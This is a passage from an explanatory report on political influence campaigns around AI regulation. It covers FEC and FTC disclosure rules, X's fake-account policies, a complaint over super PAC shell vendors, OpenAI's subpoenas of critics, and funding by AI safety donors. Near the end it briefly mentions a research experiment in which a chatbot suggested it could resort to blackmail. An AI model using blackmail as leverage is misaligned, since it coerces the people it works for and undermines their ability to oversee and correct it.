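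A meme that says "Vote against Alex Bores" is express advocacy. Words such as "elect" or "defeat" clearly qualify, and so does any message that a reasonable person could take only as a call to vote for or against somebody. "Bores would hand AI to China" is harder to classify because it can be read as criticism of his policies. Anyone who paid to promote the "Vote against" meme would have to include a disclaimer, but the meme wouldn't need one if nobody paid to promote it.

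But the nonprofit might have to report what it paid the marketing firm, because a group that spends more than $250 a year on express advocacy has to file with the FEC. It is unsettled how far this requirement applies to free posts. The law firm Wiley Rein argued in *FEC Adopts New Rules for Internet Communications and Candidate Salaries* (2023) that the cost of producing free posts is exempt. Wiley Rein had submitted comments on the FEC's internet rule for the conservative group Citizens United.

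Seven months later, a federal appeals court read the internet exemption more narrowly. The case concerned Correct the Record, a super PAC that spent nearly $6 million in 2016 while openly coordinating with Hillary Clinton's campaign. The super PAC had treated even polling and office rent as costs of its free internet posts. According to JD Supra, the court exempted only the direct costs of such posts and wanted the FEC to "sketch the bounds" of the exemption. A fee for drawing and posting memes looks like a direct cost, so the marketing firm's work may well remain exempt.

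Federal electioneering rules, which cover ads that run shortly before an election, apply to television but not to X. The FEC's *Making electioneering communications* defines an electioneering communication as a broadcast, cable or satellite ad that names a federal candidate and reaches the relevant voters within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election, even if it doesn't ask for a vote. A nonprofit that spends $10,000 a year on such ads may have to disclose some of its donors, according to Mondaq's *Federal Electioneering Communication Rules Apply Starting September 6* (2024).

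Build American AI's television campaign in Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas fell within the 60 days, so the rule would cover any of those ads that named a federal candidate. It wouldn't cover the same script on X, even if someone paid to promote it the day before the election. Congress hasn't passed the Honest Ads Act, a bill first introduced in the Senate in 2017 that would extend the rule to paid online ads but not to memes posted for free.

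Hiring an influencer to post the meme makes almost no difference to what the law requires. Axios' *FEC signals it will not regulate political social media influencers* (2023) reported that the FEC considered covering such payments and decided against it, so influencers could keep taking money for political posts without a federal duty to disclose it. Two of the six commissioners, Ellen Weintraub and Shana Broussard, objected that paying influencers is a modern form of advertising, but they voted for the rule. If a super PAC hires an influencer directly, the payment will appear in its reports. Build American AI is a nonprofit and went through an agency, so the FEC required nothing from anyone involved.

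### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, is a major reason influencers label posts as ads. Under its endorsement guides, people who take money or gifts for promoting a product should clearly disclose the connection. The guides interpret a law against deception in commerce, and the FTC isn't known to have applied them to arguments about legislation.

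The boundary is unclear because the FTC counts a whole industry as a "product". A lawyer could argue that a paid video praising American AI, made for a group funded by AI investors, is marketing for their industry. The argument would be strongest against Build American AI's early lifestyle posts about everyday uses of AI and much weaker against a script about beating China. The FTC has limited power over nonprofits, but the marketing agency and the influencers are ordinary businesses. They could reply that the videos were political speech, which courts protect more strongly than advertising. "Jonathan Doomer" is even less likely to fall under the FTC's rules, since he wasn't really recommending a product.

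Even where the guides apply, the word "ad" often satisfies them. Viewers of a shampoo ad can still identify the advertiser from the brand on the bottle, but a video about national rivalry with China may show nothing that identifies the advertiser.

### Anonymous speech and the Constitution

Some of these gaps are deliberate. In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Westerville, Ohio. She signed some of them "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", and the state fined her $100 for leaving out her name. The Supreme Court ruled for her 7–2 in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). The majority held that authors can have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as fearing retaliation or wanting readers to judge the argument without knowing who made it. It reasoned that Ohio could punish fraud and libel directly without banning every unsigned leaflet.

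McIntyre worked almost alone, so her signature made her side look slightly bigger than it was. The leading case on anonymous political speech protects someone who did, on a tiny scale, what Johnston accuses the AI industry of doing. But she spent small sums of her own money to express her own opinions. A company that invents a character for a client has a weaker claim to that protection, especially if the character pretends to support the other side.

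In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court allowed corporations to spend freely on elections, but eight of the nine justices also upheld disclosure rules for a group that wanted to advertise its film attacking Hillary Clinton. The group argued that Congress could require disclosure only for ads that explicitly urge people to vote for or against a candidate. The justices disagreed, reasoning that voters can judge a message better if they know who is behind it. They allowed for exceptions where disclosure would probably expose a group's donors to threats or reprisals.

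Congress could therefore probably require a sponsor's name on promoted posts that mention a candidate shortly before an election. Its power to require one on arguments about policy at other times is much less certain. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities give state officials the names of their largest donors, because the state had demanded far more information than it needed.

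People who favour wider disclosure argue that readers use the source of a message to decide how much to trust it. The June accounts support this argument well, because a reader who knew that a pro-AI group's vendor had written Jonathan Doomer's posts would have drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from them.

In Techdirt's *Don't Trust The Name On The PAC* (2026), the law professors Brian Sheppard and Andrew Moshirnia describe an experiment in which they asked more than 650 people to judge proposed laws before and after learning which political committee sponsored them. They conclude that misleading committee names influence even people who follow politics closely. This finding is awkward for supporters of disclaimers because it suggests that a sponsor's name can itself mislead. Most readers would learn nothing about OpenAI's president or Andreessen Horowitz from a line reading "Paid for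 by Build American AI."

Opponents of wider disclosure worry about how it would affect the people who have to comply. Three of the six groups and individuals that sent the FEC substantive comments on promoted posts opposed its proposal, and some feared that it would discourage ordinary citizens from speaking. In the Correct the Record case, Republican commissioners argued that making speakers work out which overhead costs belonged to which posts could "potentially chill political speech online". Former FEC chairman Lee Goodman made a similar case in The Hill's *Court rebukes FEC for failing to investigate 'extreme example' of coordination*, where he asked the agency to exempt staff time, software and production costs.

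These are serious objections. A large lobbying group can hire lawyers to fill in the forms, but someone who runs a small political page with one paid helper may give up. A broad rule could also expose anonymous critics of the AI companies, some of whom may work at those companies, while the most dishonest operators might ignore it.

The objections are stronger against labelling every post than against requiring organisations to report. For example, Congress could require any group that pays more than $10,000 a year for posts under invented identities to list the accounts in a public register. Someone like McIntyre would spend far less than that. Lawmakers would still have to distinguish a sockpuppet from a company mascot or an obvious comic character, and the courts might reject the requirement for speech unconnected to an election.

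### X's own rules

The First Amendment restrains governments, so X can demand more of its users than Congress can. X allows pseudonyms, but it forbids users to impersonate a real person or organisation, to use a fake identity to deceive people, or to run several accounts that interact to boost one another. Since April 2025, it has also required parody accounts to put a word such as "parody" or "fake" at the start of their names and to use a different picture from the account they parody.

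The ban on impersonation is hard to apply to "Jonathan Doomer" because the account imitated a type of activist rather than a particular person or group. The ban on deceptive fake identities fits better because the account's invented life story made its opinions look sincere.

Build American AI's description of the accounts as "parody" doesn't resolve this problem. If Jonathan Doomer was a parody, X's rules required the account's name to begin with a label, and the name that Lorenz and Johnston reported doesn't. X shows an account's name above every post, so the label would have been visible even in a screenshot of the rifle picture. The group could reply that the parody rule is meant for accounts that imitate a particular person, and that a stock character doesn't need a label. That reading is reasonable, but it leaves the account without a parody label to protect it from the ban on fake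 identities.

The staged quarrel may be the clearest breach of X's rules. One vendor ran both accounts, so X would only have to decide whether their replies to each other were meant to boost the accounts or to amuse people. "Doomers are dumb" is much harder to fault on its own, since it was open about its opinions and X lets people post opinions under a pseudonym. The same is true of Doomer Daylight, unless someone shows that its operator ran other accounts to support it.

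X can see login records that outsiders can't, so it could check much of this itself. It doesn't appear to have announced any finding about the accounts.

### The complaint about hidden payees

Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that wants stricter enforcement of campaign finance law, has filed a complaint about election spending by Leading the Future's two affiliated super PACs, Think Big and American Mission. According to the *Complaint* (2026), dated 5 May, Think Big had spent $6.7 million and reported paying 96.8 percent of it to Lantern Production Consultants. American Mission had spent $4.4 million, 94.4 percent of it with Summit Ridge Media Group.

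Both companies were formed in Delaware on 30 October 2025 and used mail centres in Nevada as their addresses. Neither had a website, and Campaign Legal Center found no customers for either outside the network. Yet Lantern had supposedly supplied polling, research, television ads, direct mail, text messages and "community media engagement". Campaign Legal Center infers that other firms did the work and that the two companies existed to hide those firms' names.

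Hiring subcontractors is legal, and a political committee doesn't normally have to list them. The FEC accepted this in 1983, when it advised Walter Mondale's presidential campaign about a media company that was separate from the campaign, had negotiated its contract at arm's length and expected to have other clients. Campaign Legal Center argues that Lantern and Summit Ridge meet none of these three conditions.

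The complaint gives an example of why the names can matter. In 1996 Woody Jenkins, a Senate candidate, used a phone-bank company with ties to David Duke, a well-known white supremacist. Jenkins admitted he had paid the company through his media firm so its name wouldn't appear in his reports. The FEC settled the case in 2002, long after voters could have used the information.

In *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*, Campaign Legal Center suggests a more ordinary motive for the AI super PACs. Their vendors may have wanted to avoid publicity for unpopular work, or trouble with politicians who expect consultants to serve only one party. This is speculation, but it fits a network that hires people to help both Republicans and Democrats.

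The evidence that the two companies are mere intermediaries is circumstantial but fairly strong. They started on the same day, chose the same kind of address and found nearly all their customers in one political network, which would be odd for unrelated businesses. But Campaign Legal Center hasn't shown who owns the companies or identified a firm that they paid.

The super PACs deny wrongdoing and say they comply with the law, according to the abstract of a Bloomberg report by Birnbaum (2026), *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*. They could also cite three FEC commissioners who argued in 2022 that a committee has to name subcontractors only when its vendor is merely a conduit for the money. Campaign Legal Center thinks that view is legally wrong, but even under it, the super PACs would lose if Lantern and Summit Ridge did no work of their own.

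The FEC can't currently decide the matter because it needs four votes to open an investigation and only two of its six seats are filled. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026) reported in October that the agency had been without a quorum since May 2025 and that its backlog had grown in a year from 154 cases to 307. President Trump had nominated two Republicans in February, but the Senate still hadn't given either a hearing.

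UA.News' *US election commission without a quorum for 19 months* has the most recent count of cases, more than 300, with 95 close to the five-year deadline for seeking civil penalties in court. The complaint about the AI super PACs is in less danger of expiring because the two companies didn't exist until October 2025. If the Commission regains its quorum, it would have until late 2030 to act on even the earliest payments.

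Campaign Legal Center could also sue the FEC, which the law allows if the agency hasn't acted on a complaint within 120 days. That period ended in early September. If the FEC ignored a court's order, Campaign Legal Center could eventually sue the accused committees directly. There is no sign that it has sued over this complaint.

Campaign Legal Center's complaint has a single count, which deals with payments by Think Big and American Mission. It doesn't concern the anonymous accounts, and it was filed four weeks before Lorenz and Johnston exposed the June pair. It names Josh Vlasto only in his official role as Think Big's treasurer. The complaint mentions Build American AI and its influencer campaign only as background and doesn't accuse the organization of anything.

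If Campaign Legal Center won, the public would learn who made the two super PACs' election ads. If one of those firms also worked for Build American AI, journalists could ask it about the accounts. Build American AI, a nonprofit, still wouldn't have to disclose its own contracts. There is no known complaint to the FEC, the FTC or a state regulator about Doomer Daylight, "Doomers are dumb" or "Jonathan Doomer", and it would be hard to identify a federal election rule that they broke.

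## The Midas Project's own interests and the industry's counter-charge

Much of the case against the network comes from The Midas Project, a very small organisation that had been campaigning against OpenAI before it investigated any anonymous account. The industry's defenders, in turn, accuse rich donors who fear AI of running a bigger influence campaign than anything Johnston has found.

Johnston came to AI from the Humane League and the Good Food Institute, which work on animal welfare and alternatives to meat. The show notes to the Future of Life Institute's *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics (with Tyler Johnston)* describe his approach as applying animal rights watchdog tactics to AI companies. In a funding appeal from late 2024, The Midas Project called its work "so adversarial" that some institutions found it hard to support. Johnston, then its only full-time employee, thought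 companies would change only when enough campaigns threatened their reputations. He admitted the early results were weak. The group's first target, the coding startup Cognition, had published an acceptable use policy but not the safety testing he wanted.

OpenAI soon became a main target. The group co-led a petition against the company in 2024, and in 2025 it and the Tech Oversight Project released *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on the company's history. Because the two groups worked together, the Tech Oversight Project's claims about who shared the June accounts' posts aren't an independent check on Johnston's.

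The Midas Project's known funding is small. It started with less than $25,000, and Johnston says it took in less than $75,000 in 2024. Its largest institutional grant by the end of that year was $31,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee and an early investor in OpenAI's rival Anthropic. On its donation page, The Midas Project promises to refuse money from the companies it monitors and from their leaders, but it doesn't mention their investors.

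There is no sign that the grant influenced what Johnston investigates, but he would surely point out a similar link if he found one on the other side. The group doesn't appear to have published a full list of its donors since then. US charities don't have to, so it has the same donor privacy as Build American AI.

### The OpenAI subpoenas

On 19 August 2025 a man hired by OpenAI knocked on Johnston's door with legal papers. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, reports that they were two 15-page subpoenas, one for the Midas Project and one for Johnston himself. Elon Musk had sued OpenAI to stop it from restructuring as a for-profit company, and OpenAI suspected that he was behind some of its critics. OpenAI asked for the name of every donor to the Midas Project, with dates and amounts, and for all documents about OpenAI's governance, which would have included confidential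 conversations with former OpenAI employees.

At least six other nonprofits received subpoenas. OpenAI's Jason Kwon defended the subpoenas as a normal part of the Musk case, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. He also wrote that the Midas Project had "suddenly" formed around the time Musk sued, and that this raised "transparency questions". In *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands*, Landymore quotes Johnston's reply that the group was 19 months old and had never spoken to Musk or taken his money.

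Kwon's dates roughly fit, since nineteen months before that exchange is March 2024 and Musk first sued at the end of February. But this is weak evidence, just like the ten-day gap between Build American AI's incorporation and the first post by "Doomers are dumb". Anyone worried about OpenAI's mission might have started a watchdog that spring, when the lawsuit was in the news. Nobody is known to have found any money from Musk.

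Even if OpenAI's suspicion was sincere, its demands went far beyond it. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that it was hard to see their relevance to the lawsuit. The judge, having seen how much evidence OpenAI was requesting, was also reconsidering how much it could seek. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on mission alignment, publicly objected to the subpoenas, though he agreed that Musk was "out to get us".

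By October 2025 Johnston had avoided handing over everything OpenAI wanted. Insurers had refused to cover his group, and at least one cited the dispute. OpenAI later won the trial against Musk, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026), so it presumably has little use for the documents now. No ruling on Johnston's two subpoenas is known.

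Johnston therefore has a personal grievance against OpenAI. So does Nathan Calvin, who gave him the "Michael Chen" email that started the Acutus investigation, because OpenAI had subpoenaed Calvin and his employer as well.

Johnston's grievance doesn't explain the presence of a button labelled "Generate Story Draft" in a website's code. It is more likely to affect which websites he looks at and how he words his conclusions, and his overstatements do tend in one direction, as when he calls Leading the Future "OpenAI's super PAC". His position matters most for Doomer Daylight, because that account attacked him, he is the main source for what it posted, and nobody has confirmed who ran it. It matters least for the June pair, because Build American AI's admission means that readers no longer have to trust him or Lorenz about the connection.

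### The chip-bill posts of January 2026

The Midas Project had applied similar reasoning to another subject in January. Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* quotes 12 conservative X accounts that attacked the AI OVERWATCH Act in just over a day. The bill, introduced by Republican congressman Brian Mast, would have Congress review exports of advanced AI chips to US adversaries much as it reviews arms sales. The posts began the day after President Trump formally approved the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China.

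Two of the accounts wrote "AI" with a lowercase L instead of a capital I, and two used the phrase "Democrats and their Deep State partners". Some described the bill as a Democratic project, although all its sponsors were Republicans. People who had looked up the bill would be unlikely to make that mistake independently. Six of the accounts had documented or apparent ties to earlier campaigns by Influenceable, a firm that pays conservative influencers.

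The group inferred that somebody had coordinated the posts and might have paid for them, and named Nvidia as the most obvious beneficiary. It also wrote that it didn't know whether Influenceable was involved, and that allies might just have shared talking points.

The times of the posts allow an even simpler explanation, that one account copied from others. The post from an account called "Not Jerome Powell" had the same typo as one account's post and the same "Deep State" phrase as another's. It went up at 5:30 p.m., after both of them, so its owner could have copied from each without seeing a script. The article's tally also looks slightly high. It counts three posts with the words "constitutionally mandated authority", but only one of the quoted excerpts, which are abridged, contains them.

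The Midas Project asked for comment on a Friday night, a day after the posts began. Nvidia, Influenceable and the nine accounts the group could reach didn't answer. Laura Loomer, one of the influencers, has strongly denied taking money for her posts in general. No one is known to have confirmed since then who paid for the posts, if anyone did.

Philip Dowdell's November article on paid promotion of Nvidia's chip sales makes a paid campaign in January more plausible. But it isn't independent confirmation, because Dowdell traced a different company, Urban Legend, and published in the same outlet. As with Doomer Daylight, the January article's evidence that something odd happened is much stronger than its evidence of who was behind it. Its cautious wording compares well with some of Johnston's later headlines.

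### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, shared one of the January posts with the comment "Correct". Two months earlier, he had accused the other side of manufacturing public opinion. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with $1 billion behind it.

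The figure comes from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with AI risk. Weiss-Blatt traces much of their money to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where donations do the most good. The largest donor is Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's organisation, Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy.

The money is concentrated, but the $1 billion went to studying the risk as well as campaigning about it, and a grant to a university laboratory for technical research isn't propaganda. Open Philanthropy replied that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on both the risks and the benefits of AI.

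Sacks's evidence that the money changed minds was a poll in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many ways for the poll to show that the money caused the gap. If the money did change American opinion, it did not make existential risk a leading concern. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, the Seismic Foundation, itself an AI safety group, found that the public ranks existential risk last among its worries about AI, after jobs and human relationships.

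*The $43 Billion Machine*, a report published in late April 2026 by the conservative policy group Bull Moose Project, gives a much larger figure. It counts $5.9 billion that effective altruist donors and people connected to Anthropic have already spent and $37.8 billion that they have pledged. About 86 percent of the total is therefore money they have not yet given. Much of that depends on Anthropic's founders selling their shares and keeping their promises, and they may well spend it on things other than politics.

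The $5.9 billion isn't all for AI either. It includes $3.9 billion in grants from Coefficient Giving, which also funds global health and animal welfare (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). About half of Coefficient Giving's 2026 budget goes to health charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Yet Buzzetti's *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report* rounds the sum up to $6 billion and describes all of it as support for "Democrats and left-wing causes".

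The Bull Moose Project also applies its 99.8 percent figure to two different groups. In the report's summary, it is the share of $611 million in political giving by the entire donor class that went to Democrats. In the press release, it covers only donations by Anthropic's founders, board and employees. The donor class in the summary includes Reid Hoffman, but his donations are poor evidence of a campaign by OpenAI's critics, because he is a longtime Democratic donor who was an early backer of OpenAI and used to sit on its board.

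Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* points out that the Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, a pro-Trump organisation. It also criticises a New York Post column that repeated the figures and quoted Nathan Leamer without saying who funds Build American AI. None of this shows that the AI industry paid for the report.

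A stronger version of the counter-charge doesn't depend on an inflated total. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety at $400 million in 2025, more than three times what Leading the Future raised for the whole election cycle. Much of that money funds research, but some goes to journalism. The newsletter Transformer discloses in *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* that Coefficient Giving is its primary funder. Transformer has published some of the most damaging reporting on Leading the Future, including Leamer's text messages about OpenAI. The funding doesn't make the messages any less real, but readers should know about it.

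### Hidden donors, paid creators and false identities

Transformer has also criticised its funder's allies. By the time it published *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, Public First Action, the rival network's nonprofit, had passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs. The nonprofit's only publicly known donor was Anthropic, which had given $20 million on condition that none of it be used to influence federal elections. The $5.5 million must therefore have come from other donors, whose names voters couldn't learn.

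The condition on Anthropic's gift limits election spending less than it seems to, because a group that uses the $20 million for staff and policy work can spend more of its other donations on elections.

Public First Action declined to discuss its donors, as a general policy. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher who gave $500,000 openly to one of its super PACs, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". The arrangement is standard, but that is an awkward defence for a group that lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue.

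Leading the Future has been more open about election money than Public First Action. It takes donations directly and reports them, while Public First Action collected money privately and then passed it to super PACs. Leading the Future is less open about the funding of Build American AI, which, according to Transformer, almost certainly has undisclosed donors too.

Both sides also pay online creators. Build American AI's agency was offering $5,000 per TikTok video. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month, enough for 20 videos at that rate. ControlAI, a British group, got 1.6 million views from one paid YouTube collaboration, compared with a total of just over 8,000 for all the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley,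 required creators to devote 60 percent of their output to AI's effects on society.

These groups described the payments openly to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The newspaper reports no case of a creator leaving out the sponsor's name, as Build American AI's early influencers did, though that doesn't prove that every video was clearly labeled. Hank Green, whose science channel ran an episode sponsored by ControlAI, said he wanted viewers to hear a range of views and that he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone. His saying so suggests that ControlAI didn't dictate his opinions.

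Being open about funding doesn't make the videos accurate, and the industry's complaint about alarmism has some basis. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, said one of his videos flopped until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, after which it drew 10 million views. The video was about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could resort to blackmail, and he had found a detail in the research paper to justify the change.

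Leamer has been just as willing to alarm people under his own name. When Senator Bernie Sanders held an online discussion of AI with two Chinese experts, Leamer wrote that Sanders had let in members of "CCP-controlled organizations", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. NonZero, a newsletter that supports international cooperation on AI, compared such tactics to McCarthyism. Readers could at least look Leamer up and discount what he wrote, which they couldn't do with "Jonathan Doomer".

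The two sides' known conduct differs most in the use of false identities. Vendors for the industry's network ran the June accounts and apparently used Acutus. Nobody is known to have traced anything similar to an AI safety group. The Bull Moose Project had good reason to publicise any fake account it found, but in its summary it alleges only front groups and hidden money. The difference may partly reflect uneven scrutiny, since the Midas Project searches for the industry's fake accounts and nobody seems to investigate the safety groups as persistently.
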